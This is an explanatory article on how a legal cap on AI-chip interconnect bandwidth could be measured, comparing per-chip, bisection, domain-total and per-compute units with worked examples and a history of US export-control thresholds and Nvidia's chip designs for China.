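# Units for an interconnect cap: bandwidth per chip, bisection bandwidth, total domain bandwidth and bandwidth per unit of compute

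## What the four bandwidth units measure

An interconnect cap is a legal limit on how fast AI chips may exchange data. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working on a single calculation, and if the connections between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A government or treaty could therefore hold back training by restricting the connections, even without limiting the chips themselves. The drafters of a cap would first have to decide what to measure.

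The interconnect consists of the links and switches that carry data between AI chips. Its bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry each second, measured in gigabytes (GB/s) or terabytes (TB/s, or 1,000 GB/s). A cap could apply to the bandwidth of each chip, the bandwidth between the two halves of a network (bisection bandwidth), the total bandwidth of a connected group of chips, or a chip's bandwidth per unit of compute (arithmetic). US export rules have used the per-chip figure, and a draft treaty uses a total between host computers. Bisection bandwidth and bandwidth per unit of compute come mainly from network engineering, where designers use them to compare machines.

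### Why training chips exchange data

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error and compute the gradient, which shows which way and how far to move each parameter to reduce the error.

No single chip has enough memory or speed to do this for a large model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the fastest connections inside AI machines, estimates the minimum number of chips for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The model's parameters, gradients and associated records would fill the usable memory of 102 NVIDIA H100 chips. Time is the harder constraint, because finishing the training in 60 days takes about 18,500 of those chips if each sustains 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate. Meta reported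 using more than 16,000, so the estimate is about right in scale.

The share of time spent on communication depends on the machine. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, Van Berkel (2026) cites a performance model of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, in which communication takes between 20 and 50 per cent of training time across several generations of chip. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Life of a Token* that communication becomes the main bottleneck in some set-ups.

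The data that chips send each other depends on how engineers divide the work. In the simplest division, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. The copies stay identical only if they all apply the same gradient, so in each step the chips run an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every chip with the sum of the values all the chips contributed.

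One common method of summing gradients across chips arranges the chips in a ring. With four chips, each divides its list of gradients into four parts and sends one part to the next chip, which adds its own values for that part and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each chip holds the finished sum of a different part. The chips then pass the finished sums around the ring for three more rounds, until every chip has all four. In total, each chip sends 1.5 times the size of its list. This approaches twice the size of the list as the ring gets longer.

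Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer of the model among chips. Each chip produces a partial result, and the chips also combine these with an all-reduce, or run its two halves separately. Unlike in data parallelism, these exchanges recur within every layer, and the calculation cannot continue until they finish. In an example from Xu and colleagues, eight chips process 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) with Llama 3.1 405B, and each chip sends about 470 megabytes in a single all-reduce. Completing it in two milliseconds requires 235 GB/s per chip in one direction.

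In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a set of consecutive layers and sends its output directly to the chip or group holding the next set. Gradients travel the same path in reverse, and neither direction uses all-reduce or all-to-all.

Expert parallelism applies to models that contain many sub-networks, or experts, and route each token to only a few of them. When the experts are on different chips, tokens move between them in an all-to-all exchange. Each chip divides its data into one slice per chip and sends every other chip a different slice, without any summing along the way. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide*, a manual for the software that runs these exchanges, assigns all-to-all to expert parallelism and all-reduce to data and tensor parallelism. An expert layer needs two all-to-all exchanges, one to send tokens to the experts and one to return the results.

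The two exchanges load a network differently. In the ring, each chip sends only to its neighbour, however large the machine. In an all-to-all with equal slices, half of all the slices must cross from one half of the machine to the other, however the machine is split into equal halves.

### Domains, networks and topology

A link is a connection between two devices that carries data both ways at once. A switch passes data from one port to another, so a chip with a handful of links can reach many others. Large AI machines arrange links and switches in at least two tiers. The fast tier is the scale-up domain, a group of chips, such as one rack, that share the fastest links and can work almost as one machine. A slower network, called scale-out, joins the domains to each other. According to Xu and colleagues, a current high-end network adapter offers 100 GB/s per port, sometimes shared by several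 chips, while a scale-up domain gives each chip hundreds of GB/s.

A domain has no standard size. It can be eight chips in one server, the 72 in an NVIDIA NVL72 rack, or as many as 9,216 in Google's Ironwood system. Xu and colleagues warn that the terminology is "not yet fully standardized", and they define a domain by whether chips can reach one another under a common scheme of addressing and management. That definition works well enough for engineers, but a statute that capped the bandwidth of "a domain" would need a firmer one, because an owner can change a management scheme in software.

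Engineers try to keep the most urgent traffic on the fastest links. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), tensor-parallel traffic stays within the high-bandwidth domains, expert and pipeline traffic uses a middle tier, and data-parallel traffic uses the outermost tier. Data-parallel volumes are large, but the chips can mostly compute while the data travels. The reported training of Llama 3.1 fits this pattern. It used 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism, so each copy of the model spanned 128 chips, and many copies ran side by side. One exception is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, which trained with 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers, so its all-to-all traffic also ran over the cluster network.

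Topology is the pattern of wiring among chips and switches. In a ring, each chip links to two neighbours. In a two-dimensional torus, the chips form a grid in which each links to four neighbours, and the last chip in each row or column links back to the first. A full mesh links every pair of chips directly, which quickly becomes impractical as chips are added, since sixteen chips would need fifteen links each. Chips can instead connect through switches, with a second layer of switches added above the first, in a tree, once the system exceeds a certain size.

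The upper layer of a tree network is expensive, so designers often give it less bandwidth than the lower layers. Oversubscription is the ratio of the bandwidth entering a layer from below to the bandwidth leaving it upwards. At 2:1, only half of what the chips can send into the lower switches can continue to the top at once. In a non-blocking network, all the chips can send at full rate simultaneously, provided that no two of them send to the same receiver.

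### Definitions and formulas

Per-chip bandwidth is the sum of the data rates of all links that join one chip to other chips:

per-chip bandwidth = number of links × data rate of each link

The formula assumes that the links have equal bandwidth. If they don't, the total is the sum of their individual bandwidths. The figures in the example below count one direction, the rate at which a chip can send. The chip can receive at the same rate at the same time, so a vendor who adds the two directions will publish a number twice as large.

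Bisection bandwidth is the least total data rate, in one direction, across any cut that splits a network into two equal halves:

bisection bandwidth = the minimum, over all equal splits of the chips into A and B, of the total rate from A to B

Bisection bandwidth is awkward to use because it is a minimum, so calculating it requires finding the worst cut. Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta (2012) note in *Bisection (Band)Width of Product Networks with Application to Data Centers* that this is hard in general, even with the complete wiring plan. The exact value for a torus of any number of dimensions was an open problem for almost twenty years before they solved it. Switches make the calculation harder still, because a switch's own capacity can be the bottleneck instead of the links.

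Total domain bandwidth adds together the per-chip bandwidths of all the chips in a domain:

total domain bandwidth = number of chips × per-chip bandwidth

Boundary bandwidth is the total data rate between a defined group of chips and everything outside it:

boundary bandwidth = the sum of the data rates of all links that leave the group

The bandwidth inside a domain and the bandwidth across its boundary are both totals for a group, so a careless draft could easily confuse them. A cap on the total inside a domain limits how large and fast a single tightly connected machine can be, but its owner could respond by joining many small domains with high-bandwidth links. A cap on the boundary limits the joining of machines, which gives the owner a reason to build one bigger machine inside the boundary.

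Bandwidth per unit of compute divides per-chip bandwidth by the chip's peak arithmetic rate:

bandwidth per unit of compute = per-chip bandwidth ÷ peak operations per second

For current chips, the natural scale for bandwidth per unit of compute is bytes per thousand operations. A chip's peak rate is higher for shorter numbers, so the ratio depends on the number format. US export rules handle the same problem with total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's arithmetic rate that weights each operation by its bit length.

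### Sixteen chips, four ways to wire them

Suppose a domain has sixteen chips. Each chip has four links of 100 GB/s in one direction and a peak rate of 1 PFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second). That rate is close to the 0.989 PFLOP/s that Xu and colleagues list for an H100 on 16-bit numbers. The table gives the results for four ways of wiring the chips together.

| Topology | Per-chip bandwidth (one way) | Total domain bandwidth (one way) | Bisection bandwidth (one way) | Bytes per thousand operations |
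|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two parallel links to each neighbour | 400 GB/s | 6.4 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 0.4 |
| 4 by 4 torus | 400 GB/s | 6.4 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Two layers of switches, 2:1 oversubscription | 400 GB/s | 6.4 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Non-blocking switch | 400 GB/s | 6.4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 |

Only the bisection column changes with the wiring, by a factor of eight. The other three values stay the same. Four links of 100 GB/s give each chip 400 GB/s, and sixteen chips have a total of 6.4 TB/s. Each chip performs a thousand trillion operations per second, so its bandwidth per unit of compute is 0.4 bytes per thousand operations.

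For the torus, the worst cut separates two adjacent rows from the other two. It severs eight links, four in the middle of the grid and four where the grid wraps round, which gives 0.8 TB/s each way. Arjona Aroca and Fernández Anta's formula also gives eight links, but they count both directions and would report 1.6 TB/s. Separating the odd rows from the even ones would cut sixteen links and give twice the correct answer. With the non-blocking switch, eight chips can each send at their full 400 GB/s to the other eight, for a total of 3.2 TB/s. In the oversubscribed tree, with eight chips beneath each of two lower switches, only half of that can pass between the two groups.

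The boundary bandwidth of this domain is zero so far, because every link leads to another chip in the group. If each server holds four chips and has its own 100 GB/s network port, the four ports give the domain a boundary bandwidth of 0.4 TB/s each way, a sixteenth of the total bandwidth inside. But boundary bandwidth depends on where the boundary is drawn. Around a single four-chip row of the torus, it is 0.8 TB/s from the chip links alone, because eight of them leave the row.

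The importance of bisection bandwidth to training is less clear than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of parallelism with a sixteen-chip layout in which each kind divides the work in two. Every chip then has four partners, one for each kind. A 4 by 4 torus can make all four direct neighbours, so that no data has to pass through a third chip. The switch would still help, because a chip could use its full 400 GB/s to communicate with one partner at a time, while a torus link offers only 100 GB/s. That advantage has little to do with traffic across the middle of the network.

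### Memory bandwidth

Each AI chip also has a connection to its own memory, usually stacks of DRAM beside the processor. The speed of this connection determines how quickly the chip can read the model's parameters and write results back. The connection carries no data between chips, so it isn't part of the interconnect, and none of the four units includes its bandwidth.

The distinction between interconnect and memory bandwidth matters because export rules have used both. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes export controls, set a threshold of 600 GB/s, with both directions added together. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest, records that the threshold applied to transfers "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories", which leaves out the memory connection. A January 2026 rule (BIS, 2026)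 uses memory bandwidth instead. It allows case-by-case licensing to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. Because the two thresholds measure different things, the roughly tenfold difference between them does not show that the US relaxed its interconnect limit.

Memory and interconnect limits also affect different uses of a chip. In van Berkel's analysis, memory limits the running of a finished model, while the network stays well below its limit. A memory threshold therefore restricts the use of models at least as much as their training, and cannot replace an interconnect cap.

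### Three tests for a unit

A unit for an interconnect cap should track training capability. If two machines have similar values but one trains a large model several times faster, the cap will either miss the machine it was meant to cover or cover one that hardly matters. None of the four units tracks capability reliably. Per-chip bandwidth, total domain bandwidth and bandwidth per unit of compute all ignore topology, as the table shows. Bisection bandwidth reflects topology, but van Berkel calls it "an incomplete predictor" because most communication patterns never use all of it. *HammingMesh* (Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for a cheaper AI network, gives an example. With 16,384 chips at 50 GB/s each, a non-blocking tree has a bisection bandwidth of 410 TB/s, but training traffic in the form of a three-dimensional torus uses at most 51.2 TB/s of it. All-to-all traffic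 from mixture-of-experts models would use far more.

Vendors should also report the unit in the same way. A threshold in GB/s is only as reliable as the figures manufacturers publish, and manufacturers can differ on whether they count one direction or both, which links they include in the interconnect, and which number format they use for the peak arithmetic rate. If two companies can read a cap differently by a factor of two, the one with the more favourable datasheet has an advantage.

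The last test is whether an outsider can check the figure without the owner's network design. Owners seldom publish that design. Avesani and colleagues find that technical reports on leading models often omit the interconnect technology, the network topology and the placement of chips, or describe them inconsistently. An inspector who knew only that the example domain had sixteen chips with four links each could fill in three columns of the table, but could not tell whether the bisection bandwidth was 0.4 TB/s or 3.2 TB/s.

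## The case for limiting bandwidth per chip

A limit on bandwidth per chip applies to a product, so officials can enforce it at the point of sale. The designer decides how many links a chip has and how fast each one runs, so every chip of that model has the same bandwidth. An export official can check a shipment by looking up the model, regardless of how the buyer will wire the chips together.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a limit on bandwidth per chip. It uses the highest transfer rate in the manufacturer's own manuals or brochures, which makes the figure simple to look up. A company therefore can't declare a lower rate to the export office than the one it advertises.

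A limit on the buyer's whole installation is much harder to apply at the point of sale than a limit on each chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which it defines by the capacity of the finished machine. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule, summarises a complaint that an installation below the threshold on the day of the sale "may be quietly upgraded by the operator" later, with parts from other suppliers. To be safe, an exporter might need an end-use statement from every computer installation in China, whatever its size. A per-chip limit avoids this problem because an owner can buy more switches and cables but can't add links to a finished chip.

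For the same reason, the limit does not need to cover network equipment. All data a chip exchanges with other chips passes through its own connections, and no switch can make those connections faster. BIS told one exporter that its 2022 controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. This would be a serious gap in a limit on networks, but it matters much less for a limit on chips.

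The limit also covers larger products that contain the chip. Under the US rules, a computer with even one controlled chip is a controlled product. One commenter asked BIS for an exemption where the exporter was not using the computer to evade the licence requirement. BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the chip control by installing the chips in another product before export.

Enforcement is harder when the seller of the chip did not design it. Many firms design chips and pay a foundry to make them. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, foundries cannot screen a customer's design files against BIS's performance thresholds and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore gave foundries a cruder warning sign, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A bandwidth threshold would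 probably need a similar proxy. A limit at the point of sale also does not cover chips that a buyer already owns or rents from a cloud company abroad.

### The older limit on each link

US export law had an interconnect limit before it had one for AI chips. Entry 4A003.g on the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence, covers equipment designed to combine the performance of several computers through external connections. It applies if those connections carry more than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, has a matching entry on its list. The US entry still had the 2 GB/s threshold when BIS reprinted it in October 2023.

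The entry sets a limit per link, which is weaker than a limit per chip. A machine with fifty parallel links of 2 GB/s can move 100 GB/s without any link exceeding the threshold. One port on a current high-end network adapter carries 100 GB/s, fifty times the threshold. A strict reading of the threshold would therefore cover most modern AI clusters.

The entry doesn't cover them because a note exempts most of the relevant equipment: internal connections such as backplanes and buses, passive equipment, "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". These exemptions appear to include both the links inside an AI server and the adapters that join servers together. Telecommunications equipment falls under a different part of the list. A very low threshold has therefore coexisted with very fast AI networks, and anyone drafting a new cap should consider the exemptions as carefully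 as the number.

### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's response

The October 2022 rule created a new entry, 3A090, for advanced chips, and exporting those chips to China required a licence that BIS would normally refuse. The entry covered chips that met both a bandwidth threshold and a compute threshold. A chip met the bandwidth threshold if it had, or was "programmable to have", an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of at least 600 GB/s, excluding connections to volatile memory. It could meet the compute threshold of 4,800 in any of four ways.

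Because the rate was "aggregate bidirectional", 600 GB/s meant 300 GB/s each way. "All inputs and outputs" included the chip's connection to its host processor as well as its links to other AI chips. Under the words "programmable to have", a chip shipped with some links switched off in software counted at its full speed if the owner could switch them on again.

The compute threshold used an early version of TPP, which counted the chip's rate in trillions of operations per second. A chip reached the threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS listed separate calculations for conventional processors, other digital units, analogue units and any combination of them, so that the threshold would also cover unusual designs.

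The entry required a licence only for chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by lowering either number. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth. Its A100 had links totalling 600 GB/s across both directions, and the newer H100 had 900 GB/s. For Chinese customers, the company produced the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic rates that matter for AI but had links of about 400 GB/s. Even with the host connection added, both chips stayed below the 600 GB/s threshold.

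The H800 was legal to sell to China because its links were below the bandwidth limit, although its compute score was more than three times the threshold. It had the same score as the H100, about 15,800, based on 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

The same 2022 rule contained a second bandwidth threshold that, unlike the first, applied regardless of a chip's compute. Entry 3A991.p covers chips that either reach 8 trillion operations per second or have a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. This control is much lighter, aimed at a few states such as Iran and North Korea, and it attracted less attention. But it shows that BIS already had a model for limiting bandwidth on its own.

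### Performance density replaces bandwidth

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the main entry a year later. In a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it announced that the new rule "removes 'interconnect bandwidth' as a parameter for identifying restricted chips". BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and its analysis of how the first rule had worked.

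According to the rule, BIS had learned that chips below the 2022 thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. CSET takes this to include the chips Nvidia had designed for China. BIS kept the compute threshold of 4,800, now called TPP, and made it sufficient on its own to restrict a chip. That change alone would have covered the A800 and H800.

But BIS also expected buyers to respond by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". It therefore added a second test, based on performance density, for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimetres. Chips with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence. For chips with somewhat lower densities, an exporter to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

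The limit on performance density makes less powerful chips a poor substitute for more powerful ones. To sell a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 without any licence or notification, a manufacturer must keep its density below 3.2, which means spreading the processor over more than 625 square millimetres. Such a chip wastes silicon and, in practice, often electricity too. According to CSET, density served as a proxy for how advanced a chip was, and it let BIS lower the compute threshold without catching many old or consumer chips.

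An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, described the aim as stopping buyers who "string them together, aggregate them in larger quantities, and achieve similar performance". An interconnect limit would make it harder to string chips together, but BIS chose to reduce the performance of individual chips and did not limit their links.

When BIS explains density in the rule, it discusses coverage and workarounds and doesn't claim that bandwidth is impossible to measure. One commenter had asked BIS to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it. BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", which contradicts both the press release and the new thresholds, and then referred the commenter to new notes on calculating TPP. When other commenters complained that the compute measure was ambiguous, BIS agreed and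 wrote a better definition, so it evidently thought it could fix ambiguity.

The regulations still used interconnect bandwidth in some places. The 150 GB/s threshold in 3A991.p stayed. The 2023 rule also treated chips designed or marketed for data centres more strictly than others, and CSET gives a high-bandwidth connection socket as an example of a feature that would identify such a chip. BIS also asked the public about a different kind of limit, on the bandwidth across the boundary of a group of chips. It asked whether manufacturers could build a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that exchanged data freely with one another but had at most 1 GB/s in at least one direction to the outside.

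### Bandwidth returns in 2025 and 2026

Once the main entry no longer limited bandwidth, Nvidia could do the opposite and reduce compute while keeping bandwidth high. Its next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP just under 2,400 and a density low enough to avoid the new thresholds. Its links ran at 900 GB/s, as fast as those of an H100.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Press reports put the thresholds at 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for interconnect and 1,700 GB/s for their sum. The government notified Nvidia directly instead of publishing a rule, so these numbers are less certain than thresholds published in the Federal Register.

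If the reported numbers are right, the H20, the chip that prompted the interconnect threshold, would have needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth alone. Its memory runs at about 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times the memory threshold, while its links and host connection together come to a little over 1,000 GB/s. The interconnect test would matter for a chip with slow memory and very fast links, which is an unusual design for training. Still, meeting any one of the three tests was enough to require a licence, so the requirement avoided the weakness of the 2022 rule.

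The January 2026 rule partly restored the role of interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits only TPP and memory bandwidth, but it also requires an applicant to declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth and an independent laboratory to confirm the figure before export. The rule names the H200 as a chip that can qualify for case-by-case licensing. The H200 has 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth and the same compute score as an H100, so it would have exceeded both 2022 thresholds.

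A note to paragraph (dd)(1) of the 2026 rule gives the kind of definition the commenter had asked for. It defines interconnect bandwidth as "the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of the IC's inputs and outputs", where IC means integrated circuit, or chip. This includes "connections over a system peripheral bus", such as the one to the host processor, but not "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package".

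The note also settles how to count a chip's connection to memory elsewhere in the machine. The 2022 rule excluded transfers to volatile memory and did not explain how to treat memory reached over a network. In 2026 BIS required every connection between a chip and memory to count toward either interconnect bandwidth or memory bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a fast link out of both totals by relabeling it as a memory connection.

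The declared figure works almost like a cap on a single shipment. The laboratory has to confirm that the chips' interconnect bandwidth is at or below the figure in the application, so an exporter who declares 400 GB/s can't ship a chip with 900 GB/s. But the rule sets no maximum for what the exporter may declare.

### Why the 2022 threshold failed

One reasonable view is that interconnect bandwidth should not be a control parameter at all. Its supporters can cite the A800 and H800, which Nvidia sold with full computing power after disabling some links. BIS decided that these chips were too close to the originals and dropped the parameter. The usual reply is that the rule failed because it covered only chips that exceeded both the computing power and bandwidth thresholds, so it did not fairly test bandwidth as a control parameter.

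The table tests that reply on five Nvidia chips, using the 2022 thresholds of 4,800 for compute and 600 GB/s for bandwidth. The link figures count both directions and leave out the host connection, but including it would not change any result.

| Chip | Compute score | Links | Both thresholds required | Either threshold sufficient | Bandwidth threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 GB/s | restricted | restricted | restricted |
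| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | restricted | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 GB/s | allowed | restricted | allowed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | allowed | restricted | allowed |
| H20 | just under 2,400 | 900 GB/s | allowed | restricted | restricted |

The reply is right that if the rule had made either threshold sufficient, all five chips would have needed a licence. It is less convincing as a defence of bandwidth, because the A800 and H800 are covered in that column on account of their compute. A bandwidth threshold of 600 GB/s alone would have let both through. Bandwidth adds only the H20, a later chip that falls below a compute threshold of 4,800.

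So the "and" explains why BIS failed to restrict powerful chips, but not why chips with slower links were still good for training, which is the more important question for an interconnect cap. A simpler explanation is that 600 GB/s was too high. The A100's own links ran at that speed, so a manufacturer had to cut their bandwidth by only a third to reach 400 GB/s.

In the Llama 3.1 example from Xu and colleagues, each of eight chips sends about 470 megabytes. This exchange takes about 1 millisecond at an H100's 450 GB/s in one direction and about 2.4 milliseconds at an H800's 200 GB/s. It would take 9.4 milliseconds with links of 100 GB/s in both directions combined, or 50 GB/s each way. These times assume that the links run at full speed, and software can hide some of the delay by computing while data travels. Even so, a cap at 100 GB/s would slow the exchange much more than the cap BIS tried.

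Manufacturers would then build chips with links of 99 GB/s, which is what the drafter of an interconnect cap wants. Designing chips to fall just under a cap defeats it only if the cap is set at the wrong level or stands in for some other quantity. BIS wanted to restrict training capability, and it used bandwidth as one of two signs of a capable chip. Nvidia reduced the bandwidth, which was the cheaper of the two to change. It later designed the H20 to fit under the compute thresholds of 2023. Bandwidth is no easier to game than compute in this respect, although cutting links is probably cheaper than redesigning a processor, since the rest of the chip can stay the same.

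### Buyers who add more chips

A per-chip limit does not restrict the number of chips, so a buyer with enough money can try to make up for slow links by buying more chips. Whether that works depends on how the buyer divides the training among them.

Adding chips works badly for tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations inside each layer. If the buyer in the Llama example doubles the group from eight chips to sixteen, each chip does half as much arithmetic. But in a ring all-reduce, the amount each chip sends rises slightly, from about 470 megabytes to about 500, and at H800 speeds the exchange still takes about 2.5 milliseconds. The chips therefore finish their calculations sooner and spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

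A compute limit has the opposite weakness. If each chip is slow but has fast links, sixteen of them can do roughly the work of eight chips that are twice as fast. BIS worried about this with smaller chips in 2023, and it is the best engineering argument for limiting bandwidth per chip, because extra chips add arithmetic capacity to a shared calculation but don't shorten the data exchange that each chip has to complete.

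A buyer can use data parallelism to get around a per-chip cap by adding chips that hold more copies of the model. These chips can send most of their gradient traffic while they compute, so a moderate cap on link speed may barely slow this kind of expansion. Adding chips stops being useful when a larger batch no longer improves the model much more per step, but a large developer can add many chips before then. The drafter would have to set the per-chip cap low enough to slow the gradient exchange too, or separately limit the number of chips.

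The 2026 rule contains a limit of that second kind. For each product, the combined TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may be no more than half the combined TPP of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States. BIS intends this partly to protect supplies for American buyers, and the limit can still allow large exports when US shipments are large. But exporters already have to report the totals, and regulators who cap bandwidth per chip could use the same reports to limit how many chips one country receives.

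### What counts as one chip

A per-chip limit depends on what counts as one chip. Modern processors often combine several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, and under the 2026 definition the connections between them don't count as interconnect. Suppose a cap allows 100 GB/s per chip. A manufacturer could put four dies in one package, join them with connections many times faster, and sell the package as a single chip with 100 GB/s of external links. The buyer would have four processors that exchange data almost without restriction.

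The package would be at a disadvantage when communicating with other packages, because its four dies would share one allowance. But tensor parallelism could run inside the package, where the cap doesn't apply, and only slower kinds of traffic would need to leave it. The cap would encourage manufacturers to build bigger chips.

A ceiling on compute closes most of this gap. BIS calculates TPP for the whole product, which CSET notes can include several separately packaged chips on one circuit board. The compute of four dies in a package is therefore counted together against the threshold. The cap needs to measure compute and bandwidth over the same boundary. If compute covers the whole board and bandwidth covers only the package, or the other way round, manufacturers will look for designs that benefit from the difference.

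Compute and bandwidth would then be separate ceilings, and a chip would need a licence if it exceeded either one, whereas the 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both. The unit would keep its appeal, because both figures are properties of the product that an official can check before the sale. The official would still learn nothing about the finished machine or its topology.

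## The case for limiting bisection bandwidth

A buyer with 4,096 chips can wire them into one machine that trains a single large model, or into 64 separate machines of 64 chips each. A limit on bandwidth per chip or per unit of compute treats the two purchases alike, because the chips and their links are the same. A limit on bisection bandwidth distinguishes them. If each chip can send 400 GB/s, the large machine has a bisection bandwidth of 819 TB/s with a non-blocking network, while each small machine has 12.8 TB/s and no data passes between them. Total domain bandwidth also differs, but it depends on which chips count as one domain. If slow cables joined the 64 machines in a chain, they might count as one domain with the same total bandwidth as the large machine, even though their bisection bandwidth would be no more than that of one cable.

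A cap on bisection bandwidth would restrict training more than use, which makes it useful to a government that worries about large training runs. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks could serve eight copies of a model with a trillion parameters. A company could fill a building with these groups of racks and sell access to the model without needing much bandwidth across the middle of the building.

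Software can reduce the amount of data that has to cross from one half of a machine to the other, but it can't get around the limit on how fast that data crosses. The transfer takes at least the amount of data divided by the bisection bandwidth. Green, Yuki and Thottethodi (2026) point out in *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* that no schedule of exchanges can make up for too little capacity across a cut.

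No law or treaty draft appears to use bisection bandwidth, but network engineers rely on it when they choose a design. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), DeepSeek chose a tree topology for its Fire-Flyer cluster because of the tree's high bisection bandwidth, and rejected a rival topology that had too little. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) explain in *TPU v4* that Google's engineers doubted a two-dimensional torus would have enough bisection bandwidth for a machine of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, the company's own AI processors. A three-dimensional torus of that size has more.

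### How it grows with the machine

In a non-blocking tree of N chips, half the chips can send to the other half at their full rate:

bisection bandwidth of a non-blocking tree = N/2 × per-chip bandwidth

A two-dimensional torus has √N columns of √N chips, and the worst cut severs each column twice, as in the sixteen-chip example. In a three-dimensional torus, each side is N^(1/3) chips long, so the cut severs N^(2/3) columns twice each. For sides of even length, this gives:

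bisection bandwidth of a 2D torus = 2 × N^(1/2) × link rate

bisection bandwidth of a 3D torus = 2 × N^(2/3) × link rate

The table applies these formulas to chips that each send 400 GB/s in total, split across four links in the 2D torus and six slower links in the 3D torus.

| Chips | Non-blocking tree | 3D torus | 2D torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.8 TB/s | 2.1 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| 4,096 | 819 TB/s | 34 TB/s | 12.8 TB/s |

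Increasing the number of chips 64-fold raises bisection bandwidth 64-fold in a non-blocking tree, 16-fold in a 3D torus and 8-fold in a 2D torus. A bisection bandwidth cap of 10 TB/s would allow 50 of these chips in the tree, about 650 in the 3D torus and 2,500 in the 2D torus.

Whether that is a loophole depends on the model. Jouppi and colleagues note that all-reduce suits a torus well, while all-to-all strains its bisection bandwidth. *RailX* (2025), a proposal for another training network, makes the same distinction. An owner who trains models without mixture-of-experts layers could switch to a torus, and training speed would fall much less than bisection bandwidth.

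Oversubscription lowers bisection bandwidth in proportion, and the ratios of successive layers multiply. With 2:1 oversubscription in one layer and 3:1 in the next, a sixth of the bandwidth remains. Most large AI clusters use trees, which *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. In most cases, then, an owner could calculate bisection bandwidth from the number of chips, their bandwidth and the oversubscription ratios.

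The owner could also meet a cap, and save money, by leaving out some of the upper switches. Adding them later would cost little compared with the machine. Van Berkel estimates that all the networking in a one-gigawatt data centre makes up 3 to 5 per cent of the construction cost.

### How much training needs

Van Berkel uses bisection bandwidth to assess whether companies could train large models in orbit. He compares a data centre of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites that each have roughly the computing power of a rack and exchange data by laser. Every rack or satellite holds a full copy of a trillion-parameter model, so only the gradient exchange of data parallelism crosses between the two halves of the network.

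He defines bisection intensity as the number of operations the whole machine performs for each byte that crosses:

bisection intensity = total operations ÷ bytes crossing the cut

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradient. Van Berkel assumes that about 12 bytes per parameter cross the cut in each step. The number of parameters appears in both quantities and cancels out:

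bisection intensity = (6 ÷ 12) × tokens per step

At one million tokens per step, the machine performs 500,000 operations for each byte. The ground-based data centre runs at about half its peak rate, or 2,000 EFLOP/s (one EFLOP/s is a million trillion operations per second). It therefore needs:

2,000 EFLOP/s ÷ 500,000 operations per byte = 4,000 TB/s

The tree network in Van Berkel has a bisection bandwidth of 28,800 TB/s, about seven times what this training requires, so a cap would have to cut it about sevenfold before slowing the training. The satellites have far less bisection bandwidth, which would limit them to about 5 EFLOP/s in a 3D torus (10 TB/s) and about 1 EFLOP/s in a 2D torus (2.25 TB/s).

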